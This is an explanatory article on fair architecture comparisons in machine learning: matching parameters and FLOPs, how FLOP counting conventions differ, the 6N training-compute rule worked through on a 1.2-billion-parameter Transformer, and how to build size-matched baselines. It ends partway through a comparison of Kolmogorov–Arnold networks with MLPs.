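# Controlling for Parameter Count and FLOPs When Comparing Neural Network Architectures

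## Why a higher score does not by itself show a better architecture

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of stored numbers, called parameters. Its *architecture* is which layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. The usual evidence for a new architecture is that it scores higher than an older one on a standard test. But networks that have more parameters or use more computation tend to score higher whatever their design. Controlling for parameter count and FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations needed to run a network) means making the two networks equal in size or computation before crediting the difference in score to the design.

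### Terms

The stored numbers are the network's *parameters*. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. A network's *FLOPs* are the number of these operations a computation needs, usually to process one input, such as an image or a token (a word or piece of a word). Parameter count and FLOPs often rise together, but one can increase without the other.

Training sets a network's parameters by repeatedly computing the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. For a language model, which predicts the next token, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

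The *training recipe* is everything about training other than the architecture, including the data, the length of training, the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) and the learning rate (how large each update is). Tuning means trying several values of such settings and keeping the best. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in seed produce slightly different networks with slightly different scores. The *baseline* is the existing model that researchers compare a new one against. In an *ablation*, they remove or swap one component of the new model, leave the rest alone, and measure what changes.

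### What would the baseline have scored?

The claim that one architecture is better than another is causal. It depends on what the baseline would have scored with the same parameters, FLOPs, data and training time, and with as many hours and trial runs spent on finding good settings. Researchers may never have run that experiment.

Published tables seldom show whether a higher score comes from a better architecture. According to *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021), most papers on new image architectures copy the baseline's score from an older publication, which may have used a weaker training recipe. This is partly because training is expensive. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) puts the cost of one training run for a language model with 8 billion parameters at roughly $100,000. A baseline enlarged to match a new model costs about as much to train as the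 new model. According to *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), scarce compute often limits academic comparisons to a single small scale, and baselines differ from paper to paper.

Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as *f*(*A*, *T*, *N*), where *A* is the architecture, *T* the training setting and *N* the measurement noise. *A* includes both size and structure, and controlling for parameters and FLOPs means separating the two.

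Training two architectures with the same care can mean using a different recipe for each. Wightman and colleagues took ResNet-50, a 2015 image network, and DeiT-S, an image Transformer with about as many parameters, and worked out a good 300-epoch recipe for each (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They scored both on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories. With the recipe made for ResNet-50, ResNet-50 scored 79.9% and DeiT-S scored 79.6%. With the recipe made for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 scored 79.2% and DeiT-S scored 80.4%. Comparing each network under its own recipe therefore gives 79.9% for ResNet-50 and 80.4% for DeiT-S. Ideally each recipe would be the best possible for its architecture, but Wightman and colleagues concede that nobody can search for the true best recipe every time.

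### Rival explanations of a gain

When a new model beats its baseline, at least six things other than a better design can account for it:

1. The new model has more parameters.
2. It uses more compute, through more FLOPs per input or a longer training run.
3. Its authors tuned it harder than they tuned the baseline.
4. It has a more modern recipe, with ingredients the baseline never got.
5. Its seed was lucky.
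6. Its authors, or the field as a whole, tried many things and reported the best.

Tuning and training recipes can improve a score more than most architectural ideas do. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a re-test by Melis and colleagues of several published advances in language modelling. The original papers had credited their gains to new architectures. When the models were compared on equal terms, the LSTM, a design hardly changed since 1997, performed best, and the gains turned out to come from tuning. Similarly, ResNet-50 scores 75.3% on ImageNet with its original recipe and 80.4% with the best one Wightman and colleagues found, with the same parameters and the same FLOPs per image. A new architecture that beat the original score by four points would still score below a ResNet-50 trained with the better recipe.

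Luck has a smaller effect, but readers of a paper can't easily detect it. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with one recipe, changing only the random seed, and got scores from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a mean of 79.72%. Someone who published only the best run would have reported a score about a quarter of a point above the mean without improving the method. The seed that scored highest on ImageNet's usual test images did not score highest on a second test set, ImageNet-V2, which suggests that much of its lead was luck.

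Selection also happens across a whole field. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good models should produce a "significant" winner. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) extends the point to shared benchmarks. Even if every team uses the test set only once, the community uses it many times, and the top model may just be the one that best fits that test set. ArchSpace, a public platform for architecture research, is partly a response to this problem and requires contributors to record failed trials and search choices along with the result.

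Rival explanations also occur together. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent work on segmenting 3D medical scans, which means outlining organs and tumours. They found new designs coupled with extra training data, pretraining that the baseline lacked, larger hardware budgets, and ensembles of twenty networks compared with single networks.

U-Mamba adds Mamba layers, a recent alternative to attention, to the U-Net, a long-established segmentation network. The original paper reported gains over the plain U-Net. Isensee and colleagues ran an ablation missing from that paper by training the same network with the Mamba layers switched off. On a kidney-tumour dataset, this network scored 85.98 (a measure of overlap with the correct outline, out of 100), against 86.22 and 86.34 for the two versions of U-Mamba. On an abdominal-organ dataset, it scored 83.69 against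 83.51 and 82.41. The Mamba layers gave no measurable benefit, and the version that used them most heavily took about twice as long to train. The original gain came from residual connections, a much older technique that U-Mamba used and its baseline did not.

Lipton and Steinhardt call ablations neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, since robustness checks and error analysis can teach as much, and ablating a large model can take too much compute. Removing a component also usually removes its parameters and FLOPs, so a drop in score may only mean that the network got smaller.

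### Why size is the first suspect

Size comes first among the six explanations because its effect is so regular. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or its compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss of Transformers, the standard architecture for language, falls as a power law in each of the three when the other two are not limiting it. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%.

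Doubling the model's size changed the loss by 5%, which was more than a drastic change of shape did in the same experiments. When Kaplan and colleagues held the parameter count fixed and varied the proportions, a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The relationship between scale and loss has held up in newer work. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. Both loss and errors on practical tasks fell steadily with compute, and only the smallest models levelled off early.

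Almost any enlargement of a network raises its score, and a new component very often enlarges the network. There are a few exceptions. Ajroldi and colleagues found that extra parameters do little when training data is scarce. Some tests are also saturated. When Isensee and colleagues scaled one U-Net from about 9 to 37 gigabytes of graphics memory, it gained nearly two points on kidney tumours but nothing on brain tumours. Finally, a training recipe that suits a small model may not suit a large one. Wightman and colleagues applied their longest ResNet-50 recipe to two image Transformers, and the one with 86.6 million parameters scored 80.4%, while the one with 22 million scored 80.6%. With an earlier recipe designed for such Transformers, the larger model had led by two points.

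Some gains are also too large for added size to explain. Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers, which let a Transformer mix each token's internal values directly with those of the three tokens before it. These layers add 0.07–0.15% to the parameter count, which should lower the loss by about 0.01% according to the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. But models with Canon layers, at sizes from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, scored 0.8 to 1.5 points higher on an average of 13 benchmarks. Allen-Zhu trained every model at its two best learning rates, and in all four settings the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. The models with Canon layers also encoded word positions differently, so the gain can only be credited to the two changes together. At the scale of a typical academic experiment, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the same improvement had generally been undetectable.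 A tie in a careful comparison can therefore mean that the designs are equal or that the experiment was too small to show a difference.

### An invented example and two real ones

Suppose model A scores 80% on some test and model B, a new design, scores 81%. B has 30% more parameters and needs twice the FLOPs.

If the one-point gap is larger than the spread between seeds, B as trained is the more accurate model on this test, and someone who wants accuracy and has enough compute has a reason to use it. The gap doesn't yet show that B's design is better, because we don't know how A would score if it were enlarged to B's size. The published numbers are consistent with three possibilities. If the enlarged A reaches 80.4%, the new design may account for about 0.6 points of the gap. If it reaches 81%, the design adds nothing. If it reaches 81.5%, B is the worse design and scored higher only because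 it was larger.

A can also be enlarged to match either B's parameters or its FLOPs. In an ordinary Transformer, FLOPs grow roughly in proportion to parameters, so an A with 30% more parameters has only about 30% more FLOPs, and an A with twice the FLOPs has about twice the parameters. A fair test compares B with both versions, because B may beat one but not the other.

Three networks that Wightman and colleagues trained with one recipe show how such comparisons turn out in practice:

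| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per image (billions) | Images per second | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 2,537 | 80.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 7.9 | 1,548 | 81.5% |
| RegNetY-4GF | 20.6 | 4.0 | 1,691 | 81.5% |

ResNet-101 is ResNet-50 with more layers and no new ideas. It has 74% more parameters and nearly twice the FLOPs, and it scores 1.1 points higher. A paper that presented it as a novel architecture, with ResNet-50 as the baseline, would look much like the paper on model B.

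RegNetY-4GF, a later convolutional design, makes the same gain over ResNet-50 with fewer parameters and slightly fewer FLOPs, so neither parameter count nor FLOPs can explain the gain. Wightman and colleagues tuned the training recipe for ResNet-50, so it did not favour RegNetY-4GF either. This is decent evidence for the design, though it comes from a single pair of models. But RegNetY-4GF processes a third fewer images per second than ResNet-50 on the same hardware, which puts its speed close to that of ResNet-101, at the same accuracy.

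### Better design or best model

Papers often conflate whether a design is better at equal parameter count and FLOPs with whether the resulting model is the best available. These questions require different evidence, and a method that is valid for answering one can invalidate the answer to the other.

Someone who wants the best available model may use extra data, longer training and an ensemble of twenty networks. Public leaderboards suit that purpose, as Isensee and colleagues acknowledge, but the same freedom makes their rankings useless for deciding which method is better. Picking the seed that scored highest is also reasonable when the aim is to deploy one network. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) gives a statistic for this case, the expected score of the best of *n* trained models, and argues that it is more informative than the average when a final model can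 come from a pool of candidates. The best single run is a poor guide to the quality of a design, though, because its score depends on how many runs were done.

*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* distinguishes a type of model from one trained instance of it, and the right statistical test depends on which is being compared. McNemar's test, which compares two networks' answers item by item on the same test set, can show that one trained network beats another. Comparing the architectures requires training each one several times and testing the two sets of scores, for example with the Mann–Whitney U test.

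A comparison between models matched on resources is incomplete unless it specifies which resource was matched. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) note that researchers commonly match parameter counts and call the comparison fair, although one of the models may be much slower. In *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that the verdict on looped models, which run the same layers more than once, depended on which resource was matched. Reusing layers can help compared with a shallower network that has the same number of parameters, but that benefit may not hold against a network of the same depth whose layers are all distinct.

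## How parameters and FLOPs are counted

A parameter count is mostly simple addition, and the main disagreement is whether to include the vocabulary table. A FLOPs count depends on which operations you include, so two papers can both match FLOPs and still match different quantities. For the language model worked through below, conventions used in published papers give between 1.1 and 7.9 billion FLOPs per token.

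### Four kinds of layer

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and the entries of those matrices, called *weights*, make up nearly all of its parameters. The simplest case is the dense layer, which turns *n* numbers into *m* numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant (the bias), so the layer has *nm* weights and *m* biases. Each output takes *n* multiplications and *n* additions, so the layer takes 2*nm* FLOPs, or two per weight. Most shortcuts for estimating compute use this ratio.

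The ratio does not hold for a convolution, the standard layer of image networks, because it slides small filters across the image and reuses the same weights at every position. A layer with *D* filters, each covering a patch of *K*×*K* positions and all *C* input channels (in the first layer, the colours), has *K*²*CD* weights. If each filter is applied at *H′*×*W′* positions, the layer needs 2*K*²*CD*·*H′W′* FLOPs. A larger image therefore needs more FLOPs but no extra weights. *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (Dollár, Singh and Girshick, 2021) shows that a designer can quadruple a network's FLOPs by doubling the number of channels, which also quadruples the parameters, or by doubling the height and width of the input, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

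FLOPs are easy to miscount. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the correct general formula for a convolutional layer but has an error in its worked example, which applies 16 filters of size 5×5 to a 400×400 image with five channels, moving two pixels at a time. The layer has 2,000 weights and 200×200 output positions, so at two FLOPs per weight per position it needs 160 million FLOPs. The page gives 1.024 trillion, 6,400 times too many, because it uses the image's side length (400) instead of the filter's (5).

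Attention, the layer that lets a Transformer combine information across tokens, has four weight matrices. They turn each token's vector, of width *d*, into a query, a key and a value, and later into an output. In the common "grouped-query" version, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which shrinks the key and value matrices to a smaller width *d*ₖᵥ and gives the layer 2*d*² + 2*d*·*d*ₖᵥ weights in total. The layer also compares each query with the keys of the other tokens and mixes their values accordingly. This step has no weights but takes 4*ds* FLOPs per token for a context of *s* tokens, so a longer context increases FLOPs without adding parameters, just as a larger image does in a convolution.

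The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. In the gated version, one matrix widens the vector from *d* to *f* numbers, a second matrix of the same shape produces a gate that multiplies the result element by element, and a third narrows it back to *d*. The older ungated version has only two matrices.

| Layer | Parameters | FLOPs in one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, *n* inputs to *m* outputs | *nm* + *m* | 2*nm* |
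| Convolution | *K*²*CD* + *D* | 2*K*²*CD*·*H′W′* per image |
| Attention | 2*d*² + 2*d*·*d*ₖᵥ | 4*d*² + 4*d*·*d*ₖᵥ + 4*ds* per token |
| Gated feed-forward | 3*df* | 6*df* per token |

### Conventions that change the answer

The table counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Chips usually do the pair in one instruction, so some counting tools and most papers on image networks count it as one FLOP, but chip specifications count it as two. Dollár and colleagues count one, while Bianco, Cadene and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures*, count two for the same kind of network. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks with Modified Beam-Search* (2021) reports "no clear consensus" and picks one. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) doubles the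 figures it takes from computer-vision papers to make them comparable with the rest.

Wightman and colleagues reported 4.1 billion FLOPs per image for ResNet-50, counting each multiply-add as one operation. Counting the multiplication and addition separately gives 8.2 billion. Either convention works if a table uses it throughout, but a paper that copies its baseline's figure from elsewhere and counts its own model differently can make one model appear to need half as many FLOPs as it does.

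Papers also differ on whether their FLOP counts include training. Image papers usually report the FLOPs for a forward pass, one run of the network on one image. Language-model papers often report the FLOPs for training on one token, which adds the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Training takes about three times as many FLOPs as the forward pass alone.

Activation functions, the non-linear functions between matrix multiplications, usually count as zero FLOPs. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) adds them to PyTorch's built-in counter, at three FLOPs per number for SiLU and six for GELU. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) also counts softmax, position encoding and normalisation. These choices make little difference in an ordinary Transformer. With SiLU at three FLOPs, the activation and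 the gate together add about 0.03% to the FLOPs of a feed-forward layer of the size in the example below. The difference is larger for designs that do much of their computation in the activations, such as spline networks.

Papers differ in how they count FLOPs for the vocabulary matrices. At the input, a language model turns each token into a vector by copying one row of an embedding table, which takes no arithmetic. At the output, it multiplies by a matrix of the same size to score every entry in the vocabulary, which takes 2*dV* FLOPs for a vocabulary of *V* entries. Many models store one matrix for both uses, which is called tying. *NITP* (2026) correctly counts the output layer and not the input table. Kaplan and colleagues counted neither, and *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) follows them.

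A token in a language model can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, which make up half the context on average, so the attention term becomes 2*ds* rather than 4*ds*. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counts it this way, while the script in *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open 70-billion-parameter model, counts the full context for every token.

### Why training costs about 6*N* per token

Language-model papers often estimate training compute as 6*ND* instead of counting FLOPs layer by layer, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The formula assumes that each parameter requires about six FLOPs per token across the forward and backward passes.

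A weight *w* connects an input *x* to an output *y*. In the forward pass, the network multiplies *x* by *w* and adds the product to *y*, which takes two FLOPs. In the backward pass, it already has the error at *y*, meaning how the loss would change if *y* changed. To pass that error to the previous layer, it multiplies the error by *w* and adds the result to the error at *x*, which takes two more FLOPs. To work out how *w* should change, it multiplies the error at *y* by *x* and adds the result to a running total over the batch, which takes another two. The total is six FLOPs per weight per token.

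*μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule correctly to an image network, with a formula of six times the forward multiply-adds, but explains it wrongly. It describes the six as two multiply-adds forward and four backward, which taken literally would be twelve FLOPs.

The derivation assumes that the backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass. Epoch AI found that this ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1. It is 1:1 for the first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass an error to. The optimizer also uses FLOPs on every weight, about 18 for the widely used Adam, but only once per batch. With the batches of about a million tokens in the example below, that adds roughly 0.0003% to the total. The optimizer's work matters only for very small batches, where a dense network can approach 3:1. Epoch AI's measurements agreed with the theory only after corrections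 to a counting tool that miscounted parts of the backward pass, so the derivation supports the 2:1 ratio better than the measurements do.

The 6*N* rule leaves out the attention comparisons, since they use no weights. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term on purpose, and *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* repeats the justification that it is relatively small whenever the model's width exceeds a twelfth of its context length. That condition is too loose, because an ordinary Transformer layer has about 12*d*² weights, so at that threshold the attention comparisons take as many FLOPs as everything the rule counts. *ForgeTrain* puts them at 18.8% of the total for a context of 4,096 tokens.

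The 6*ND* rule also excludes recomputation, as *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) points out. To save memory, many training runs use activation checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass. If a run recomputes every layer once, it performs nearer 8*N* FLOPs per token.

The rule also assumes that a model uses each weight exactly once per token. Convolutions and looped models use weights more than once, and mixture-of-experts models leave most of their weights unused for any given token.

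### A worked example

The baseline in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 24 layers, width 2,048, 32 attention heads, 8 key-value heads, a gated feed-forward width of 5,632, a vocabulary of 65,664 and a context of 1,024 tokens.

Each head handles 2,048 / 32 = 64 numbers, so the eight key-value heads need matrices of width 8 × 64 = 512. The query and output matrices have 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304 weights each, and the key and value matrices have 2,048 × 512 = 1,048,576 each, for 10,485,760 in total. The feed-forward layer has 3 × 2,048 × 5,632 = 34,603,008 weights. One layer therefore has 45,088,768 weights, and 24 layers have 1,082,130,432.

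| Part | Parameters (millions) | Training FLOPs per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 251.7 | 1.51 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 830.5 | 4.98 |
| Vocabulary matrix (tied) | 134.5 | 0.81 |
| Attention over the full context | 0 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1,216.6 | 7.90 |

The total matches the 1.217 billion parameters that Zhao and colleagues report, which means they store the vocabulary matrix once. The normalisation layers add about 0.01%.

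Without the vocabulary matrix, 6*N* gives 6.49 billion FLOPs per token. With it, 6*N* gives 7.30 billion, 12% more for the same network. The higher figure is better here because the output layer multiplies by that matrix. If the model stored separate input and output matrices, *N* would be 1.35 billion and the rule would give 8.11 billion, which is too high because it counts FLOPs for the input lookup.

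For attention, Ma and colleagues add 12 × layers × heads × head width × context, which here is 12 × 24 × 32 × 64 × 1,024, or 0.60 billion. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, argue for half that because each token attends to only half the context on average, which lowers the total from 7.90 billion to 7.60 billion. At a context of 4,096 tokens, the full-context term would grow to 2.4 billion, about a quarter of the total, with no change in the parameter count.

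Zhao and colleagues' formulas, which leave out the output layer and count attention at the lower rate, give 6.79 billion. Their description says that a factor of three covers the forward pass, the backward pass and activation checkpointing, but the first two alone account for all of it. These problems don't undermine their comparison, because every model in it has the same output layer, but their 6.79 billion isn't comparable with another paper's 7.90 billion.

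A formula in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) gives 7.90 billion FLOPs for this model, which matches the table. But the paper treats this as the count for a forward pass and multiplies it by four to get the training count. The formula's coefficients already include the backward pass, so the training figure of 31.6 billion is four times too high. Counting only forward multiply-adds and ignoring attention comparisons and the output layer gives only 1.08 billion.

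### The output layer and the dispute over model size

The omission behind the 12% gap in the example also helped to produce a well-known disagreement about the best size for a language model. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model size with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute grows as compute to the power 0.88. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 7.6 times bigger, with little increase in data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of 0.5, which means the same increase in compute should go equally into about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data.

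Porian and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two datasets in more than 900 runs. When they copied Kaplan and colleagues' main settings, including leaving the output layer out of the parameter count, they got powers of 0.86 and 0.84 on the two datasets. When they changed only the parameter count, to include the output layer, the powers fell to 0.70 and 0.71.

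The omission has such a large effect because the share of compute it hides depends on model size. In the smallest model, the output layer held 4.84 million of the 5.17 million weights, so leaving it out hid 93.5% of the compute. In the largest model, it hid 8.4%. The omission therefore understated the parameter count and compute of small models by the same large factor. On a log-log plot of best model size against compute, this shifts the points for small models equally far down and to the left, which moves any slope below 1 closer to 1.

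The rest of the gap came from training settings, not counting. Shortening the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, brought the power to 0.60, and tuning the batch size and optimizer settings for each model size brought it to 0.52 and 0.50. The output layer accounts for 48% of the total shift on one dataset and 38% on the other, though these shares might change if the corrections were made in a different order. Porian and colleagues note that the output layer's effect fades with scale, since it is a tiny fraction of a very large model. However, most academic comparisons of architectures use small models.

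They also tried adding the attention comparisons to the count. This raised the compute of each model by 10–21%, but the powers barely changed because the added share was similar at every size. Leaving out part of the compute does little harm when that part is about the same fraction of every model's total, but it biases the comparison when the fraction differs between architectures. For example, counting with 6*N* will make a new design that replaces feed-forward weights with more attention comparisons appear to use less compute than it does.

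### One name, several networks

Two FLOPs figures for the same model name sometimes differ because the networks themselves differ. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin et al., 2022) compared 36 image classifiers that at least two of four public model libraries offer under the same name. For eight of them, the highest FLOPs count was more than 10% above the lowest.

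The largest gap was for SqueezeNet 1.0, a small network meant for cheap hardware. The version in the Torchvision library needed 819 million FLOPs, 2.31 times as many as the version in the ONNX library. Montes and colleagues conclude that the ONNX library was distributing SqueezeNet 1.1 under the name of version 1.0. The library advertises version 1.1 as needing 2.4 times less computation than 1.0, but its files for the two versions had the same FLOPs. Counting a multiply-add as two operations for only one of the libraries could also produce a gap near two, but it would not explain why the two ONNX files match.

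ResNet V2, an image network that comes in three depths, showed gaps above 85% at every depth, largely because of resolution. The original paper uses images 224 pixels wide, while the TensorFlow Model Garden versions use images 299 pixels wide. Since the FLOPs of a convolution grow with the number of positions, that alone should raise the count by about 78%. The Keras version of the 50-layer network also differs in structure, with larger strides in some of its convolutions. It needs 3.49 billion FLOPs against 4.12 billion for the ONNX version, yet it scores slightly higher on ImageNet, 76% against 75.81%. The choice of library alone could therefore change the FLOPs of a "ResNet V2 50" baseline by 18%.

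Montes and colleagues used several counting tools for the different libraries and treated their outputs as interchangeable, so some of the smaller gaps could come from the tools. This probably matters little for forward passes, since Epoch AI found that many packages count those correctly.

### What a paper must state

A reader can compare two FLOPs figures only if both papers give enough detail to convert one into the other:

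- The unit: one image at a stated resolution, or one token at a stated context length.
- Whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two.
- Whether the figure covers the forward pass only or all of training, and if training, whether it includes recomputed layers.
- Whether it includes the output layer, and whether attention covers the full context or only the tokens each token can see.
- Whether activation functions, normalisation and softmax count, when the design puts unusual amounts of work there.
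- The exact network and version, and the tool or formula behind the count.

*N* also needs a careful definition. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines *N* as the model's "active" parameters and counts all non-embedding parameters as active, which leaves it unclear whether the output layer is included. For networks with many zero weights, a paper also has to state whether it counts all stored weights or only the non-zero ones. *BARTER* (2026) counts every parameter stored in the exported model, because several of the sparse training methods it compares export full-size matrices, including the zeros.

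A paper can state its counting rules in a few lines. *BARTER* counts only convolutions and matrix multiplications, treats a multiply-add as two FLOPs, and sets the FLOPs for training from scratch at six times the forward multiply-adds. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) lists the operations it includes, among them the output layer and both attention products. Where no rule is clearly right, a paper can report more than one count. *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks* (2026) deals with networks whose neurons are often silent, so many multiplications involve a zero and need not count. The rules for such networks leave several choices open, and the paper computes its operation count under five conventions.

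## How a size-matched baseline is built

A size-matched baseline is the older design, resized to match the new model in parameters, FLOPs or another measure of resource use. To build one, a researcher chooses which measure to match and which dimension of the network to change, finds the nearest size the network can take, and reports the remaining difference. The choice of measure matters most, because some designs outperform the baseline at equal parameters but underperform it at equal FLOPs.

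### Choosing the budget and the dimension

The natural budget is the resource that limits the model's users. On a phone with little memory, that is the parameter count. For a detector that must classify an event within microseconds, FLOPs are closer to the real limit. A researcher who only wants to know whether an idea is good has no such limit to guide the choice, and should run two comparisons, one matched on parameters and the other on FLOPs.

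A researcher can match the two networks' sizes by enlarging the baseline or shrinking the new model. Enlarging the baseline leaves the new model as published but adds a training run that takes a lot of compute. Shrinking the new model takes less compute and keeps the baseline at a size people have already tuned it for, though the new model may perform worse at the smaller size.

In a Transformer, the usual dimensions to change are the width, the number of layers and the feed-forward size. Take the 1.217-billion-parameter Transformer of Zhao and colleagues, with 24 layers, 32 attention heads and a width of 2,048, and suppose a new component adds 5% to its parameters. The baseline then has to grow to 1,277.4 million parameters, and it can do so in several ways:

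| What changes | Nearest size | Parameters (millions) | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, in multiples of 32 | 2,144 | 1,286.0 | +0.67% |
| Number of layers | 25 | 1,261.7 | −1.23% |
| Feed-forward size, in multiples of 64 | 6,016 | 1,273.2 | −0.33% |
| Feed-forward size, any whole number | 6,045 | 1,277.5 | +0.01% |

Adding layers is the coarsest adjustment, because each one adds 45 million parameters. Width can change only in steps, because it must be divisible by the number of heads. Changing the feed-forward size allows an almost exact match, but it puts all the extra parameters in the feed-forward blocks. It also adds no attention computation, whereas extra width or depth does, so baselines built in these three ways can have nearly the same parameter count but different FLOPs.

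The formula of Kaplan and colleagues, in which doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, can be used to roughly estimate the effect of any remaining size difference. A baseline 1.23% too small should have a loss about 0.09% too high, which matters little if the new model wins by 2% but could account for most of a 0.1% win. When an exact match is impossible, making the baseline slightly too large is safer than making it too small, because the error then favors the baseline.

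### A matching algorithm

*Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the pattern of connections inside a layer affects accuracy. The researchers had thousands of networks to match, so they automated the matching. They divided each layer's neurons into 64 groups and drew a graph showing which groups pass information to which. In an ordinary dense layer, every group passes information to every other. A sparser graph has fewer connections, so it needs fewer FLOPs at the same width, and a fair comparison has to make up the difference.

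The researchers widened each sparser network until it used about as many FLOPs as the ordinary, fully connected network, counting a multiply-add as one operation. If all the layers had the same width, the algorithm raised that width one unit at a time and kept the first size whose FLOPs exceeded the reference. The baseline for CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small photographs into ten categories, had 512 units per layer and needed 2.89 million multiply-adds. A network with about an eighth of the connections would have to grow to roughly 800 units per layer to use as many.

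Convolutional networks usually have several stages of different widths, and there a single step is too coarse. You and colleagues' smallest convolutional network had stages of 64, 128 and 256 channels. Widening the first stage to 65 while keeping the proportions takes the others to 130 and 260, which adds about 3% to the FLOPs. The algorithm therefore works in rounds:

1. Widen the narrowest stage one channel at a time, scaling the others in proportion, until the total is as close as this step allows.
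2. Fix that stage.
3. Repeat with the narrowest of the remaining stages.

By the last round, each step changes only the widest stage, and changes that stage's FLOPs by about 0.8%. Every network ended up within 0.5% of the reference. Because the rule for uniform networks stops just above the reference, the remaining difference slightly favours the sparse networks.

The differences in error were much larger than that leftover difference. Over five seeds, the fully connected network misclassified 33.34% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the best sparse network 32.05%. The best of 3,942 graphs is bound to have benefited from some luck. The graphs in the region that did well across all the architectures tested are more reliable evidence, and they had an error of 32.50%.

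The algorithm changed only width, but the finding depended on depth. You and colleagues repeated the experiment with MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of dense layers) of other depths. The same graphs tended to do well with seven layers instead of five, but the ranking reversed with three. Their explanation is that a sparse network needs several layers before information from every group reaches every other. Network size also mattered. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected convolutional network with 64 channels did better than most sparse versions, but at 16 channels the sparse versions did better again. A comparison at equal FLOPs therefore held only for the size and depth tested. Equal FLOPs also did not mean equal speed, since their sparsest networks trained at about half the speed of the fully connected one.

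### The gated feed-forward rule

One common change is adding a gate to a Transformer's feed-forward layer, and here algebra replaces the search. The older, ungated layer widens each token's vector from *d* to 4*d* numbers, so its two matrices have 8*d*² weights. The gated layer's three matrices have 3*dh* weights, where *h* is its hidden width. Setting 3*dh* = 8*d*² shows that shrinking the hidden width from 4*d* to 8*d*/3, about 2.67*d*, keeps the parameter count the same. The FLOPs also stay the same, apart from the few that the gate's element-by-element multiplication adds.

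Without this rule, adding a gate at the full hidden width of 8,192 to a Transformer of width 2,048, with the same 24 layers, attention and vocabulary as Zhao and colleagues' model, would raise the parameter count by about a third, from 1,191 million to 1,594 million. It would then be hard to tell whether any gain came from the gate or from the extra parameters.

The rule seldom gives a convenient number. At width 2,048 it gives 5,461.33, and Zhao and colleagues used 5,632, the next multiple of 256. That is 3.1% more and adds 25 million weights across the 24 layers, or 2.1% of the whole model. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the extra weights would lower the loss by about 0.15%. This does not affect comparisons among models that all have the same gated layer, but it would slightly favour the gated layer in a comparison with an ungated layer of width 8,192.

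### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks against multilayer perceptrons

Matching two very different designs is harder because no simple rule converts one into the other. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) made a matched comparison between MLPs and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which Liu and colleagues had introduced earlier that year as an alternative to MLPs. An MLP has one weight per connection and a fixed activation function at each neuron, while a KAN learns a separate curve for each connection. Each curve is a spline, made of polynomials of degree *K* (the spline's order) that join smoothly across *G* intervals. Yu and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because the two networks had different numbers of parameters or FLOPs.

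They first worked out what a layer costs. For *n* inputs and *m* outputs, with *a* for the FLOPs of one fixed activation function:

| Layer | Parameters | FLOPs for one input |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | *nm* + *m* | 2*nm* + *am* |
| KAN | *nm*(*G* + *K* + 3) + *m* | *nm*[9*K*(*G* + 1.5*K*) + 2*G* − 2.5*K* + 3] + *an* |

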